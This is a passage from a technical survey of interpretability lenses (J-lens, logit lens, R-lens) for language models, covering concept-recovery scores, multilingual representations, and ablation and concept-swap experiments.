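The J-lens also led on the remaining four prompt sets, but how much it recovered depended heavily on the set. *The Jacobian lens*, the online tutorial, gives these scores for Qwen3.5-0.8B:

| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Other languages | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Implied themes | 0.053 | 0.003 |
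| Rhymes | 0.039 | 0.031 |

A lens that ranked one in twenty concepts first and missed the rest would score 0.05, so neither lens found much in the last two sets. This may be partly because the model is too small to infer themes or plan rhymes.

### Other languages

Each multilingual prompt asks a simple question in a language other than English, and the expected word is the answer in English. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), and Claude answers 大 (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens shows 大 along with the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese".

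The logit lens does much worse than the J-lens over the whole multilingual set, but the two give similar readouts on this example. Both show "opposite", then "big" or "large", then the answer, though the J-lens shows "Chinese" one layer earlier. The tuned lens ranks the model's output first and "big" further down.

Gurnee and colleagues then swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer". They edited only the directions for these English words, but the model's Chinese answer changed to 长 (long).

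Some English words in these readouts merely translate the prompt. On the tutorial's French prompt about the season after summer, the J-lens ranked "season" as high as second and "summer" as high as twelfth, while the logit lens ranked both 999th or lower at the same depths. The prompt contains the French for both words, so the model only had to infer "autumn". The Chinese example avoids this problem because its prompt contains "small" and the expected word is "big".

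### English or a language-neutral concept

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English in its middle layers and separately tracks which language it should answer in. Alternatively, the model may hold a concept that belongs to no language, and the lens shows it in English because a lens can only return words.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives two reasons to doubt the first explanation. The vectors for a word and its translation probably point in similar directions and differ mainly in a part that marks the language. English vectors may also be a little longer, which would spread their scores more widely and put more of them at the top of the list.

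Similar directions alone could produce both results in the Chinese example. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of a meaning part and a language part. "Big" is BIG plus English, 大 is BIG plus Chinese, and the two words for "long" combine LONG with English or Chinese in the same way. All the parts are at right angles to each other, each meaning part has a squared length of 1, and each language part has a squared length of 0.5. Suppose also that an activation is exactly BIG plus Chinese, with no English part. The table shows each word's inner product with that activation, before and after a swap of "big" for "long".

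| Word | Score before the swap | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 大 (big) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| "big" | 1 | 0 |
| 长 (long) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "long" | 0 | 1 |

Before the swap, "big" ranks just below the Chinese answer. The swap subtracts the vector for "big" and adds the one for "long". Their English parts cancel, so the activation becomes LONG plus Chinese and the answer changes to 长. The real experiment is therefore good evidence that the model uses the meaning, but it doesn't show that the meaning is in English.

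A J-lens fitted on mostly English text also favours English. It measures which words an activation makes more likely on average over that text, and in English text a language-neutral idea of bigness would lead to "big" far more often than to 大. This may be why, in *Sparse Readout Prism*, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese gave words in different languages for the same activation.

The logit lens, which needs no fitting text, also shows English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used it to follow simple multilingual tasks through the layers. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the readouts gave the English word before the word in the target language, whatever languages the task involved.

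Later papers interpret this finding differently. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) lists it as support for language-neutral concepts. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) cites it as evidence that middle layers anchor other languages to the dominant one.

Dumas and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on a lens. They gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts and copied the activation at the last token of one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. For example, the first prompt might ask for "book" in Italian and the second for "lemon" in Chinese. What the second prompt then produced depended on the layer:

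| Layer of the copied activation | Output of the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied activation carried the output language but not yet the concept, so the model's representations of the two must be at least partly separate. The word "Chinese" in Gurnee and colleagues' readouts fits this result.

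Next, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over prompts with five different input languages, and put the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. The correct Chinese word became more likely. This suggests that the model doesn't keep a separate version of the concept for each language, because averaging separate versions should have produced a muddle. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Aya 23 8B, which was trained to be multilingual. The concepts were all simple, and the researchers did not test words with no equivalent in other languages.

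This experiment is good evidence against separate concepts for each language, but it doesn't settle the dispute over whether the shared concepts are English. If the model converted every input into an English concept, the average of the five would be that same concept, and the test would still succeed.

The evidence from grammar has a similar limit. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They then trained classifiers to detect grammatical properties such as gender and tense in up to 23 languages, and found the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. For some properties, languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

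When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the Llama classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. They suggest that the model's internal common language may be concepts rather than English words, but add in a footnote that the concepts probably lean towards English.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) has the clearest evidence of such a lean. It used the logit lens to track English function words, which are grammatical words such as "the". These carry hardly any meaning, so they are unlikely to appear as the nearest name for a neutral concept. On prompts that go from English to Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the total probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was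 Russian or Chinese, the target script stayed improbable until layer 24. Patching, which needs no lens, pointed to the same layers. These prompts start from English, so some of the effect may come from the input.

Lens readouts are not always in English, however. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied the J-lens to a model processing 948 English sound clips. Among top-ranked readouts that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% were Chinese. On one music clip, the word for "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

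*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared three models at the first token of their written reasoning. Qwen-3 moved towards English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. Those two stayed close together until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it.

These results suggest that models hold simple concepts in a form that many languages share, with a bias that varies between models and probably reflects their training text. In a recovery test, "big" counts as a hit whichever side of the dispute is right. But a tester who accepts only English words will underrate a lens on a model whose readouts are often Chinese. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) gets around this for the logit lens by adding up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages.

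### Misspellings

Each typo prompt contains a misspelled common word, such as "resturant", and the expected word is the correct spelling. This was the easiest of the six prompt sets for the tutorial's J-lens.

A vocabulary usually has no token for a misspelled word, so the model receives the word in pieces and has to identify it from them. It may do this in the same way that, by the outside reviewer's account, models recognise names. At the token "Jordan", the model combines "the current token is Jordan" with "the previous token is Michael", and uses the combination as a key to look up facts about the person. For a word in pieces, attention would bring the earlier pieces to the last one, and the next stage of the layer would use the combination to retrieve the word. The split-word experiment by Gong and colleagues is consistent with this, since the model's later activations identified "airport"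 after it had processed "air" and "port".

For a misspelling, the lookup has to work from a slightly wrong spelling. Success with a common mistake like "resturant" may be less impressive than it sounds, because the model has probably seen it many times and may have learned it as a second spelling of the word. A tester could check this with made-up misspellings that hardly anyone has ever typed.

The model could also get the word from the rest of the sentence. Most readers and most models could complete "We made a reservation at our favorite" without seeing the next word. If "restaurant" is already in the readout at "favorite", its appearance one word later doesn't show that the model corrected anything.

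A result in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) suggests that context isn't the whole explanation. The paper studies Mamba models, which carry a memory called a recurrent state from token to token instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. It builds a J-lens for this state and compares it with the ordinary J-lens for the residual stream. On typo prompts in Mamba-2, the state lens scored 0.706 and the ordinary one 0.303. For most prompt sets, reading the state just before or just after the model processed the chosen token made little difference. Typos were the exception, because processing the token itself writes the correction into the state. If the model had already predicted the word from the sentence, the correction should have been in the state before that token was processed.

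Misspelling is the only kind of noise in the six sets, and it affects a single word in a short prompt. A high score therefore doesn't tell an overseer how a lens copes with a long transcript, contradictory documents or pages of irrelevant text. A few other experiments go a little further:

- **Encoded text.** *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* examined a model that writes its reasoning in code. The logit lens showed the plain English for the word the model was about to finish, most accurately at around layer 58. A small model then turned these readouts into legible paragraphs, which worked better than the raw readouts but leaves room for the small model to fill gaps with guesses.
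- **Longer lists.** Wang and Reid gave Mamba models lists of 80 words and checked at later commas which earlier words were still readable. Earlier words could stay readable in the recurrent state while their visibility in the residual stream changed. A tester who read only the residual stream could take a word for lost when the model still had it.
- **Irrelevant concepts.** Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while thinking of citrus fruit, and "orange" topped the J-lens list partway through "crookedly". Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often, but still more often than if the prompt had never brought it up. Merely mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it.

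The last result suggests that a lens could mislead someone reading a long transcript. If a document mentions blackmail in passing, "blackmail" may appear in the readout even though it is irrelevant to the model's task. None of these experiments tests which version the lens shows when the model is given two sources that contradict each other.

### Implied themes

An association prompt is a short passage that suggests a concept without naming it. In the earlier example, a woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing and holding up their phones, and the expected word is "fame".

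The tuned lens recovers almost nothing on these prompts because the tester reads the activation just before the full stop. If the model gives the full stop a probability of 95%, training rewards the tuned lens for dividing the other 5% among tokens that could also come next, such as a comma or "and". "Fame" would make no sense as the next token, so training does not reward the lens for ranking it highly. The J-lens can still show it, because the passage could easily go on to mention the woman's fame.

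Even so, the J-lens often misses implied themes, and not only in very small models. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested the J-lens on Qwen3.6-27B, where it found 9.8% of the association concepts, compared with 62.0% of the multihop ones. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in free text, named 45.1% of the association concepts.

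The NLA's lead suggests that the activations contain more about these themes than the J-lens shows. But the NLA is itself a language model, so it may infer "fame" after decoding from the activation that the passage involves strangers, phones and a shop. De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether such descriptions reflect the model under study or the knowledge of the model that writes them.

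Some of the J-lens's misses may also come from where the association test reads the activation. The test reads the token before the full stop, but the outside reviewer noted that the model seems to store a summary of a sentence, such as the fact that it expresses grief, on the full stop itself. Reading the full stop as well would show how many of the misses are due to the choice of token.

The tester's choice of word is a bigger problem here than in the other sets. Four plus three has only one answer, but a careful reader could say the passage about the shop is about celebrity, harassment or loss of privacy. A model that represents the woman as the target of a viral scandal may represent the theme as "shame" instead. A strict test would count all of these as misses.

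One remedy is to show each passage to several people who haven't seen the expected words, and keep it only if most of them name the same theme. The tester would then accept every word that a fair share of the readers gave. This at least lets a group decide instead of one author, though the model might still interpret the passage differently from all of them.

Another way to score lenses is to ask which concept a lens's list of tokens fits best, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues did in a separate experiment. For each of 334 concepts, they built a vector from texts that express the concept and texts that don't. A model turned the J-lens's top ten tokens for that vector into a short summary, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the matching concept from ten descriptions. It was right 85.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. This kind of scoring would give credit for "celebrity" when the description says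 "fame".

The figure doesn't show that the J-lens recovers themes well. Each of those vectors is built to isolate one concept, while an activation from a real passage represents many things. Picking from ten options is also much easier than naming a theme unaided, and the model that writes the summary may add its own interpretation.

When "fame" does appear, the model may only have reacted to individual words such as "strangers", "pointing" and "phones", which could each make "fame" slightly more likely without any understanding of the scene. A good control would keep those words but change the story, with strangers in a supermarket car park pointing and holding up their phones because a car is on fire. If "fame" ranks just as high there, the lens has picked up a loose association with the words.

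### Rhymes

Each poetry prompt gives the first line of a rhyming couplet, and the expected word is one that could end the second line. The tester reads the activation at the end of the first line, where the next token is a line break, so the tuned lens fails for the same reason as before. The J-lens counts a range of later tokens, and the rhyme is only one line away, well within that range.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the line "The soldier marched into the night," and the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before Claude had written any of it. Claude then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed to "morning light".

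The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative than the change in the rhyme. Strengthening "light" would be expected to make the model write "light", but the model also replaced an earlier word so that the new ending would make sense. The outside reviewer takes this as evidence that the model represents the ending word in advance and then works out what should come before it.

However, "morning light" is a common phrase, so the direction for "light" might make "morning" more likely even without a rhyme. A tester could check this by making the same swap in prose, or by choosing a new rhyme that rarely follows any one word. The example is also a single couplet, so it doesn't show how often such swaps work. There is some independent evidence of planning, since *J-Space* notes that Anthropic had already traced poetry planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language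 Model*.

Without a swap, "fight" could appear in a readout even if the model had not planned to write it. Few common words both rhyme with "night" and suit a soldier, so "fight" would appear if the model were only representing several of them as candidates. A tester could compare the rank of "fight" with those of "sight", "light" and "knight" at the line break, and check over many couplets whether the model then writes the highest-ranked rhyme.

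Low scores on this set also need a control. In Mamba-2, Wang and Reid's state lens scored 0.101 on poetry, far above the tutorial's J-lens, though Wang and Reid count ranks only up to 100, so the two figures may not be comparable. When they scrambled the order of the numbers in the state before applying the lens, the score fell by only 0.052, so about half of the original score did not depend on what the state contained.

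The line break may hold more than a planned rhyme. Yan and colleagues divide J-lens readouts into key concepts and predictions of the next few tokens, and here the words that could open the second line compete with the rhyme word that ends it. The model may also still be identifying the kind of text. The reviewer's team gave Qwen 3.6 27B the line "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. The J-lens showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and soon afterwards "song" or "poem". When the prompt made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens mostly disappeared and the genre appeared earlier.

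The same tokens appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and other ambiguous sentences, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. Pushing activations away from them made the model worse at working out the context, though the team calls these results preliminary. A poetry test that listed only rhymes would have counted all these readouts as misses.

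## Whether the model uses the direction that the lens reads

A word may appear in a lens's readout without affecting the model's answer. To test this, researchers remove the concept from the part of the activation that the lens reads, or replace it with another, and see whether the answer changes.

### Making a model say a word

Researchers were scoring interpretability tools by intervention before the J-lens existed. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared how well the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and linear probes could steer a model's output. They picked ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", that could lead to any of the topics. With the two lenses, they raised the topic word's score and converted the edited scores back into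 an activation. The intervention succeeded if the model then mentioned the topic. Another model judged whether the text was still coherent and relevant to the prompt.

The lenses did better than SAEs and probes on these topics, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. But success varied between topics and models, and the interventions often made the text less coherent. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Bhalla and colleagues also cite earlier work on a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that predict a model's behaviour are not the ones that steer it.

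Making a model write about a word by adding that word's lens vector is weak evidence that the model uses the vector in its own reasoning. A lens vector is a direction for saying a word, so adding the vector for "coffee" should make a model write about coffee whether or not it was using that vector before. Editing one concept and looking for a change in a different word is more informative. For example, researchers can edit "spider" and check whether the model still gives "8" as the number of legs.

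### Removing a concept

Ablation removes an activation's component along one lens vector. For an activation h and a vector v, the new activation is

h − (h · v / v · v) v

The model continues from there, and the researchers compare its next-token probabilities with the ones it normally gives. They measure the difference with KL divergence. If P(x) is the normal probability of token x and Q(x) is its probability after the ablation, the KL divergence is the sum over the vocabulary of

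P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero if the ablation doesn't change the model's output probabilities. Suppose the model normally gives "8" a probability of 90% and one other token 10%. If the ablation makes the two tokens equally likely, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. If the ablation swaps their probabilities, it is 1.76 nats.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's vector for the expected concept on multihop prompts. Ablating the J-lens vector changed the output roughly twice as much, by KL divergence, as ablating the logit lens or tuned lens vector for the same word. The text describes an ablation at the readout position, but the chart caption describes one at all positions, so a replication should try both.

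A large KL divergence shows that the output changed, but not that it changed because the model lost the concept. When a model is nearly certain of "8", the divergence depends almost entirely on how much probability "8" loses, so it is about the same whether the model switches to "6" or to a random word. The divergence could also differ between lenses partly because the removed components differ in size. If an activation has a larger component along the J-lens vector than along the logit lens vector, removing the larger one disturbs the model more. A tester could check this by removing components of equal size in random directions.

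The R-lens's developers measured lost accuracy instead. On 30 multihop questions, they ablated each lens's vector for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token, first in half of the layers (the earlier half) and then in all of them. For each question, they sampled eight answers before the ablation and eight after it, and used a small OpenAI model to grade them. Ablating R-lens vectors reduced accuracy much more than ablating J-lens or logit lens vectors on nearly all models. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers.

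These ablations suggest that R-lens vectors affect the answer, and more than J-lens vectors do, even though R-lens vectors are no longer true first-order effects. The gap was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the developers had chosen the best of several R-lens versions for that model. They also used only thirty questions, which is a small sample no matter how many answers they draw for each, and they removed concepts without trying to replace them.

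The model may still be using a concept even when an ablation has little effect. A lens vector approximates the direction the model uses, so the outside reviewer expects an ablation to remove only a fraction of the concept. Pushing the activation further in the opposite direction removes more, but also magnifies any error in the vector.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried a much broader ablation. At every token position, across a band of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left out the vectors for words the model was already likely to output, so that the ablation wouldn't just delete the answer. Sonnet 4.5 normally gets almost all the two-hop questions right, but the broadest version of this ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

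The effect varied across fourteen tasks. Sonnet did about as well as usual at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, classifying sentiment and finding an answer within a passage. It did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summarisation and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths word problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read intermediate results from its text. These results suggest that J-lens vectors as a group carry much of what the model needs for silent reasoning, but they don't show what any one vector does.

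### Replacing one concept with another

A coordinate swap is a more specific test because it checks for a particular new answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6", as predicted, and few other kinds of interference would produce exactly that number.

Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the original concept and its replacement. The amounts of the two vectors in an activation h are

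c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The swapped activation is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two numbers in c. Everything in h at right angles to both vectors stays as it was.

The pseudoinverse is necessary because related words have similar vectors. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, and an activation contains 3 of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". The inner products are 3.3 for "spider" and 2.3 for "ant", but most of the 2.3 comes from the similarity between "ant" and "spider". The pseudoinverse recovers the amounts 3 and 0.5, and the swap exchanges them. Researchers can also multiply the change by a factor, α. Setting α = 2 overshoots the exchange, giving −2 of "spider" and 5.5 of "ant".

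Gurnee and colleagues applied the swap at all token positions on 50 two-hop factual prompts, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the replacement.

| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Opus 4.5 | 70% |

Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens vectors succeeded substantially less often on all three models. A damaged model might give the right answer by luck, for instance by saying that any animal has four legs, but luck is very unlikely to explain 35 successes out of 50. The difference between Haiku and the larger models is only eight prompts, so it could be due to chance.

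The failures are harder to interpret. The model may have produced its answer without using the intermediate concept, the swap may have been too weak, or the model may be unable to answer correctly for the replacement concept.

The template lens can also swap names that are too long for the J-lens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven template changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors of the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. Across 112 pairs, J-lens swaps worked much less often when the concept had several tokens, while the template lens's success rate held steady.

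A swap can also replace a plan. Another prompt lists a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and asks the model to consider whether to repeat the last choice or switch. One version says the last outcome made the model happy, and the other says it made the model sad. Both versions name both strategies, but at the end of the prompt the J-lens shows "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these plans changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. The model would probably have given the same letter both times if the edit had merely confused it. The outside reviewer found this example especially persuasive and could not think of a good alternative explanation.

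### Whether the concept's vector already contains the answer

Swapping "spider" for "ant" might change the model's answer without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. Spiders and the number eight often appear together in text, so the vector for "spider" might point partly towards "8" and the vector for "ant" partly towards "6". The swap would then insert the new answer directly.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the concept with swaps of the answer over different ranges of layers. If the vector for "ant" worked only because it contained some "6", it should take effect at the same depth as the vector for "6". Concept swaps took effect earlier than answer swaps, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and looks up its number of legs later.

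The timing is good evidence against a smuggled answer in most cases, but the comparison covers only successful swaps on Sonnet 4.5. Because it reports a median, some of those swaps may still have worked by smuggling in the answer. Other models may also differ. The reviewer's team found prompts on which swapping the concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well in Qwen 3.6 27B.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues took several prompts about France and swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time. The model then gave China's capital, main language or continent, depending on which the prompt asked for. A vector that contained only "Beijing" could not have produced all three answers. However, a general idea of Chineseness could, as in the reviewer's champagne example, and the timing of the swaps is better evidence against that explanation.

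### A concept vector built without the lens

A successful J-lens swap shows that the J-lens vectors can change the answer. It doesn't show how much the model also relies on the rest of the activation, which holds most of the variance. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate vector for each concept without using the lens:

1. They collected prompts that imply the same concept, such as China, through different clues and that ask different questions about it.
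2. They averaged the model's activations over these prompts and subtracted the average for all concepts. They call the result a probe.
3. They split the probe into a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.
4. They swapped one concept for another along each part separately.

The table gives the share of 90 two-hop prompts on which the model's answer changed to match the new concept.

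| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder of the probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space part therefore had about twice the effect of the much larger remainder. The last row shows a test of whether the remainder worked without the J-space. Later layers might read the new concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where still later layers would use it. To prevent this, the researchers held the activation's J-space coordinates for the original concept at their values from a normal run. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared.

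The 6% figure may understate the remainder's influence, because holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. If the remainder indicates France while the J-space still indicates China, the model has conflicting information. The result shows that the J-space usually overrides the remainder when the two conflict, but it doesn't quite show that the remainder would have no influence if the J-space indicated neither country.

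The gap was even larger when the model silently picked an item from a category and then named it. This time the researchers scaled every change to the same size, so the J-space part had no advantage from its size. Swapping the J-space part of the concept vectors put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Swapping the remainder had no effect when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed.

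### When a readable concept makes no difference

A model may use a direction in one task but not in another. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with a Spanish passage that never names its language. They gave the model four kinds of task: naming the language, inferring something else from the language, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage changes language partway through. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

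| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

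Across eight passages, the swap changed the answer on essentially every trial where the model had to name the language or infer something from it. It had almost no effect when the model had to continue the passage or notice the foreign sentence, although "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts at similar rates in all four kinds of task. The same paper reports a similar difference between tasks for a hidden count of the characters in a line.

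Someone who has only the readout can't tell whether the model uses the direction, because "Spanish" is just as prominent when the model doesn't use it as when the answer depends on it. A recovery test would count a hit in both cases.

The result shows that the model doesn't need "Spanish" at the question's tokens to keep writing Spanish, but it leaves open whether the model uses "Spanish" at the passage's tokens. The researchers swapped the word only at the question's tokens, so the passage's activations were still intact, and attention could have carried the language over from them when the model continued the text. Swapping the word at the passage's tokens would test whether the model uses it there.

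### Swaps that fail on number words

The swap of France for China was part of a larger test of countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, Gurnee and colleagues used four items and four kinds of question, which gave 48 swaps. The swaps succeeded 42 times with countries, sometimes with months, rarely with animals and never with number words. In total, 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

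Swaps failed mostly where the original concept's vector was only weakly aligned with the activation. This partly follows from the formula, since exchanging two vectors hardly changes an activation that contains 0.2 of one and 0.1 of the other. After most failed swaps, the model still gave the right answer for the original item, but the answer for the new item had often risen in the ranking. This suggests that many swaps moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

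The number-word failures therefore don't show that the model handles numbers without the J-space. Some number swaps do work. In (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, they worked for the intermediate results 21 and 42 but not for the 4 or the 17. Like the 4 and the 17, the number words appeared in their prompts, so the lens vectors may match numbers that the model works out better than numbers that it reads. Testing this would require some prompts in which the model reads a number and others in which it works out the same number.

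### Outside reviews of the causal claims

Anthropic invited several researchers to comment on the paper before publication. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory behind the paper's title. According to that theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. It predicts that a swap like the one in the Spanish passage should affect deliberate tasks but not routine ones. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they accept the result on that passage and regard it as a close match to the theory. Since the paper supports their theory, their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication would be.

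Their suggestions for further tests are more useful. One is adapted from psychology, where researchers ask people either to give a response that comes to mind or to withhold it. In the model's version, a sentence might mention croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model must name either the country the sentence implies or a country it does not describe. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on 63 items that the model normally handles well in both forms, and ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept.

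The effect depended on the layer. Ablating the "France" vector between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The model could still name France after ablation between layers 38 and 54, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. Ablating a different country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect. The model seems to need the early representation of France to avoid the word, but not to say it. A single ablation across all layers would have mixed these two effects.

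Dehaene and colleagues also describe preliminary results from a test in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, "river" always comes last if "violin" comes first. Ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when other words came between these two, but not when they were next to each other.

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious are more cautious in a commentary published in the same collection. They call the research an important step but are uncertain about parts of the case that the J-space is a global workspace. The two-hop swaps test a narrower claim, since a model could use "spider" to work out the number of legs even if its J-space lacked other features of a workspace.

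The outside reviewer who wrote the third commentary on the J-lens finds the two-hop experiments convincing overall but has more doubts about experiments in which the model writes a long text after an intervention. If an edit stops the model from writing one word, its absence can change everything that follows, even if the edit did not otherwise affect the model's reasoning. The two-hop tests largely avoid this problem because the researchers score only the next token.

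## What a missing concept does and does not show

Swaps and ablations can test a concept that appears in a readout, but when the expected word never comes near the top of the list, the tester has to work out why. The lens may have failed to read a concept that the activation holds, or the concept may have no one-word name for the lens to return. The model may also be using the information in a form that doesn't correspond to any word.

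*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that some J-lens readouts make no sense to the researchers who built the lens, even in the middle layers, where it works best. They don't know whether the cause is noise from the averaging, concepts without one-word names, or content they failed to recognise.

### Noise in the first third of the network

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38, on a scale of 0 to 100. In these layers, the scores look nearly random, with no small group of words standing out, and the J-lens vectors lie mostly within a few of the residual stream's many dimensions. A lens can't detect any part of an activation at right angles to all its vectors, so most of an early activation has little effect on the readout.

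Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations. The J-lens may break down in early layers because its average Jacobian has to relate them to a distant final layer. Alternatively, these layers may hold nothing the model could put into words. The statistics can't distinguish between these explanations because they all come from the lens.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment that reads activations without the lens. They took forty sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and ended each with a blend of two countries. This is possible because a token enters the model as a vector, called its embedding. The researchers mixed α parts of country A's embedding with 1 − α parts of country B's. At each layer, they measured how far the blended activation h lay along the line from the activation for pure B to the one for pure A:

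(h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with α. From around layer 38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at a threshold value of α, as if the model had selected one country.

The jump is good evidence that something changes in the model at about the depth where the J-lens becomes readable. It doesn't show that the early layers are empty, since their activations followed the blend and so held information about both countries. After the first few layers, the J-lens detected some of this information, ranking the country highly when the input was pure but not when it was blended.

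### What the R-lens reads in early layers

The R-lens, which changes three rules in the J-lens's backward pass, gives better evidence that the tool causes part of the noise. Its developers applied both lenses to the same models. The table gives their examples, with layer numbers instead of percentages.

| Token | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
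| "Jordan" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | against | Ranked first at layer 4 | Never at this token |
| "Verona" | Italy | Ranked first around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000 |
| A brief mention of Albert Einstein | physicists | Top ten around layers 6 to 17 | Not in the top ten |

The R-lens had no advantage in average pass@10 on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. On every other model, it scored higher both in the first half of the layers and across all layers, by a margin that grew with model size.

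This pattern fits the developers' suspicion that errors build up as backpropagation passes through more layers, since larger models usually have more layers. But larger models may also look up more facts in their early layers, which would give a better lens more to find. Comparing models of similar size but different depth would help separate these explanations.

The R-lens also returned far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers. That alone doesn't make its readouts informative, because a lens could avoid such tokens by repeating the input. Some of its early readouts do little more than that. On the Mars prompt, it returned a Chinese token meaning "of colour" after "color", and "fifth" after "fourth".

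Similar caution applies to the probes that the developers trained to estimate how early a concept becomes readable. A probe that separates ten famous athletes may only be detecting their names, which are in the prompt, so its success wouldn't show that the model had already retrieved their sports.

The R-lens's developers say its success shows it is "clearly false" that early layers contain nothing for a lens to surface. They are right that these layers hold readable content. The lens surfaced "Japan", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and removing R-lens vectors from the first half of the layers made most models' answers less accurate.

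The evidence is weaker for the claim that the early layers hold concepts the model is ready to reason with or talk about. All five examples in the table could be automatic lookups. The first half of the layers also extends beyond 38% of the depth, so some of the R-lens's advantage there may come from layers that the J-lens can already read.

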